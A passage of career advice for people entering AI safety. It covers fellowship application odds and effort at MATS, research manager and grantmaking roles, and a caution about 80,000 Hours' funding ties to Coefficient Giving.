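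Grantmaking has the same shortage of supervisors as research. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving has successfully hired people straight from university, but can take on only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers.

### What this means for applicants

A junior applicant should not read too much into one rejection. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 summer applicants had applied before. They did better than first-timers, mostly in getting through the early stages. They may have improved, or people who came close the first time may have been more likely to try again.

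Fellowship applications take a lot of time. One applicant reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application that led to no offer, including 13 on questions from particular mentors (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). The applicant recommends writing the general part carefully and reusing it, because most fellowships ask similar questions. According to The Cognitive Revolution, MATS in practice requires some finished research, so someone without any would probably gain more from completing a small project than from sending another application. For a junior researcher with a first published paper, a research management contract is worth considering because it shows them how five mentors work within three months.

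Experienced professionals should look first at jobs where their experience already counts. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years of experience in areas such as project management, people management or research. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* says that enjoying helping people matters more in that job than wanting to do research. For grantmaking, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* recommends experience as an investor, manager or recruiter, along with some knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which is trying to hire grantmakers, so its advice may be too enthusiastic about those jobs.

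Professionals should also ask an employer which experience it would count before spending months on courses. Because hiring is slow and uncertain, they are safer keeping their current job until they have an offer or a paid trial.
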